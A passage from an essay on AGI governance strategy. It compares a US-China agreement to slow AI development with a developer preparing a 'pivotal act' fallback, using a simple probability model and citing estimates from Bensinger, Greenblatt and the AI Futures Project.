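Abraham and colleagues extend the model to many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. Caution is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. This suggests that an agreement will be easier to keep if states sign it well before anyone is close to AGI. Neither model uses measured payoffs, so the models can show the direction of an incentive but not how strong it is for the US or Chinese government.

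### If no agreement comes

The best reply to Critch, made by Rob Bensinger of MIRI in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, is that his criticism may leave people with no plan at all. Bensinger distinguished actions that are unlikely to *cause* a bad outcome from actions that are unlikely to be *followed* by one. When US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from faulty tests, but far more harm followed from having no tests. Similarly, a careful developer that refuses to stop its rivals will not destroy the world through a botched attack, but a rival may destroy it a year later.

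Bensinger wanted people to discuss pivotal acts openly for years in advance, because he feared that a developer would otherwise make its plan at the last minute. He argued that even someone who sees only a small chance that a pivotal act will be needed shouldn't make the idea unmentionable, since that would mean giving up in the worlds where one is needed. His opponent in the thread gave a 2 to 5 percent chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution. Bensinger gave the same range for the chance that, if anything saves the future, it will be a gradual process, and proposed that each side take the other's idea seriously in public.

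The break-even model can show when preparing a fallback raises the total chance of success. Suppose a developer prepares a pivotal act but uses it only if there is no agreement. The total chance of success is then *cd* + (1 − *c*)*ab*, compared with *cd* if nobody prepares. But if Critch is right, preparing lowers *c*. The table gives the lowest value *c* can fall to before preparing does more harm than good, again with *a* at 5 percent, *b* at 50 percent and *d* at 30 percent.

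| Chance of agreement if nobody prepares | Lowest chance at which preparing is still worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 50% | 45% |

Preparing a fallback plan is worthwhile if an agreement is unlikely, even if it severely damages diplomacy, but if an agreement has an even chance, reducing that chance by five percentage points is too much. Bensinger's and Critch's advice may therefore each be right in different political conditions, and a developer that adopted a fallback plan when governments were indifferent might have to abandon it once they began to negotiate.

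Much of the useful preparation would do little to lower *c*. Alignment research raises *a*, and a developer can publish it without threatening anyone. A secret plan to attack rivals, by contrast, would frighten governments and competitors. A developer could do the research and leave the decision whether to use force to a public authority, although this would satisfy Bensinger only if the authority could act in time.

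### How delay changes the odds

An agreement that eventually fails may still help the AI route by giving researchers time to raise *a*. With the original figures, an agreement lasts long enough 30 percent of the time. Suppose that when it breaks down early, the extra research has raised *a* from 5 to 20 percent. The AI route's chance of success is then 10 percent instead of 2.5 percent, and the overall chance of success once states have signed rises from 30 to 37 percent.

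The effect of time on *a* could be much larger. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the chance that AIs take over under different amounts of political will. He puts it at 7 percent with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75 percent with almost no effort. In the intermediate plans, the US government secures one to three years, or a leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety. The figures are personal judgments, but they show how someone less pessimistic than Yudkowsky can still value delay very highly.

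Yet Greenblatt recommends working mainly on the plans that rely on companies. This is consistent with his estimates, because the plan with the best outcome may be the one people are least likely to adopt, and an extra person may achieve more inside a company than in diplomacy. The break-even calculation compares whole routes, but an individual deciding where to work must also consider how much they can change each probability.

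In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States and China. The group estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like this plan will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that states adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe, compared with 2.5 percent for the AI route in the first example. The comparison is loose because the two sets of figures come from different people, and Kokotajlo is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about solving alignment given enough time.

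Delay could also lower *a* if chip production continues during an agreement that later collapses. Developers would then resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as before, and would have less time to notice mistakes. The proposal would therefore let each country disable the other's new data centres remotely, or have the centres built in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. If that worked, a collapse would return the world roughly to the compute it had when the agreement began, while researchers would keep what they had learned about alignment.
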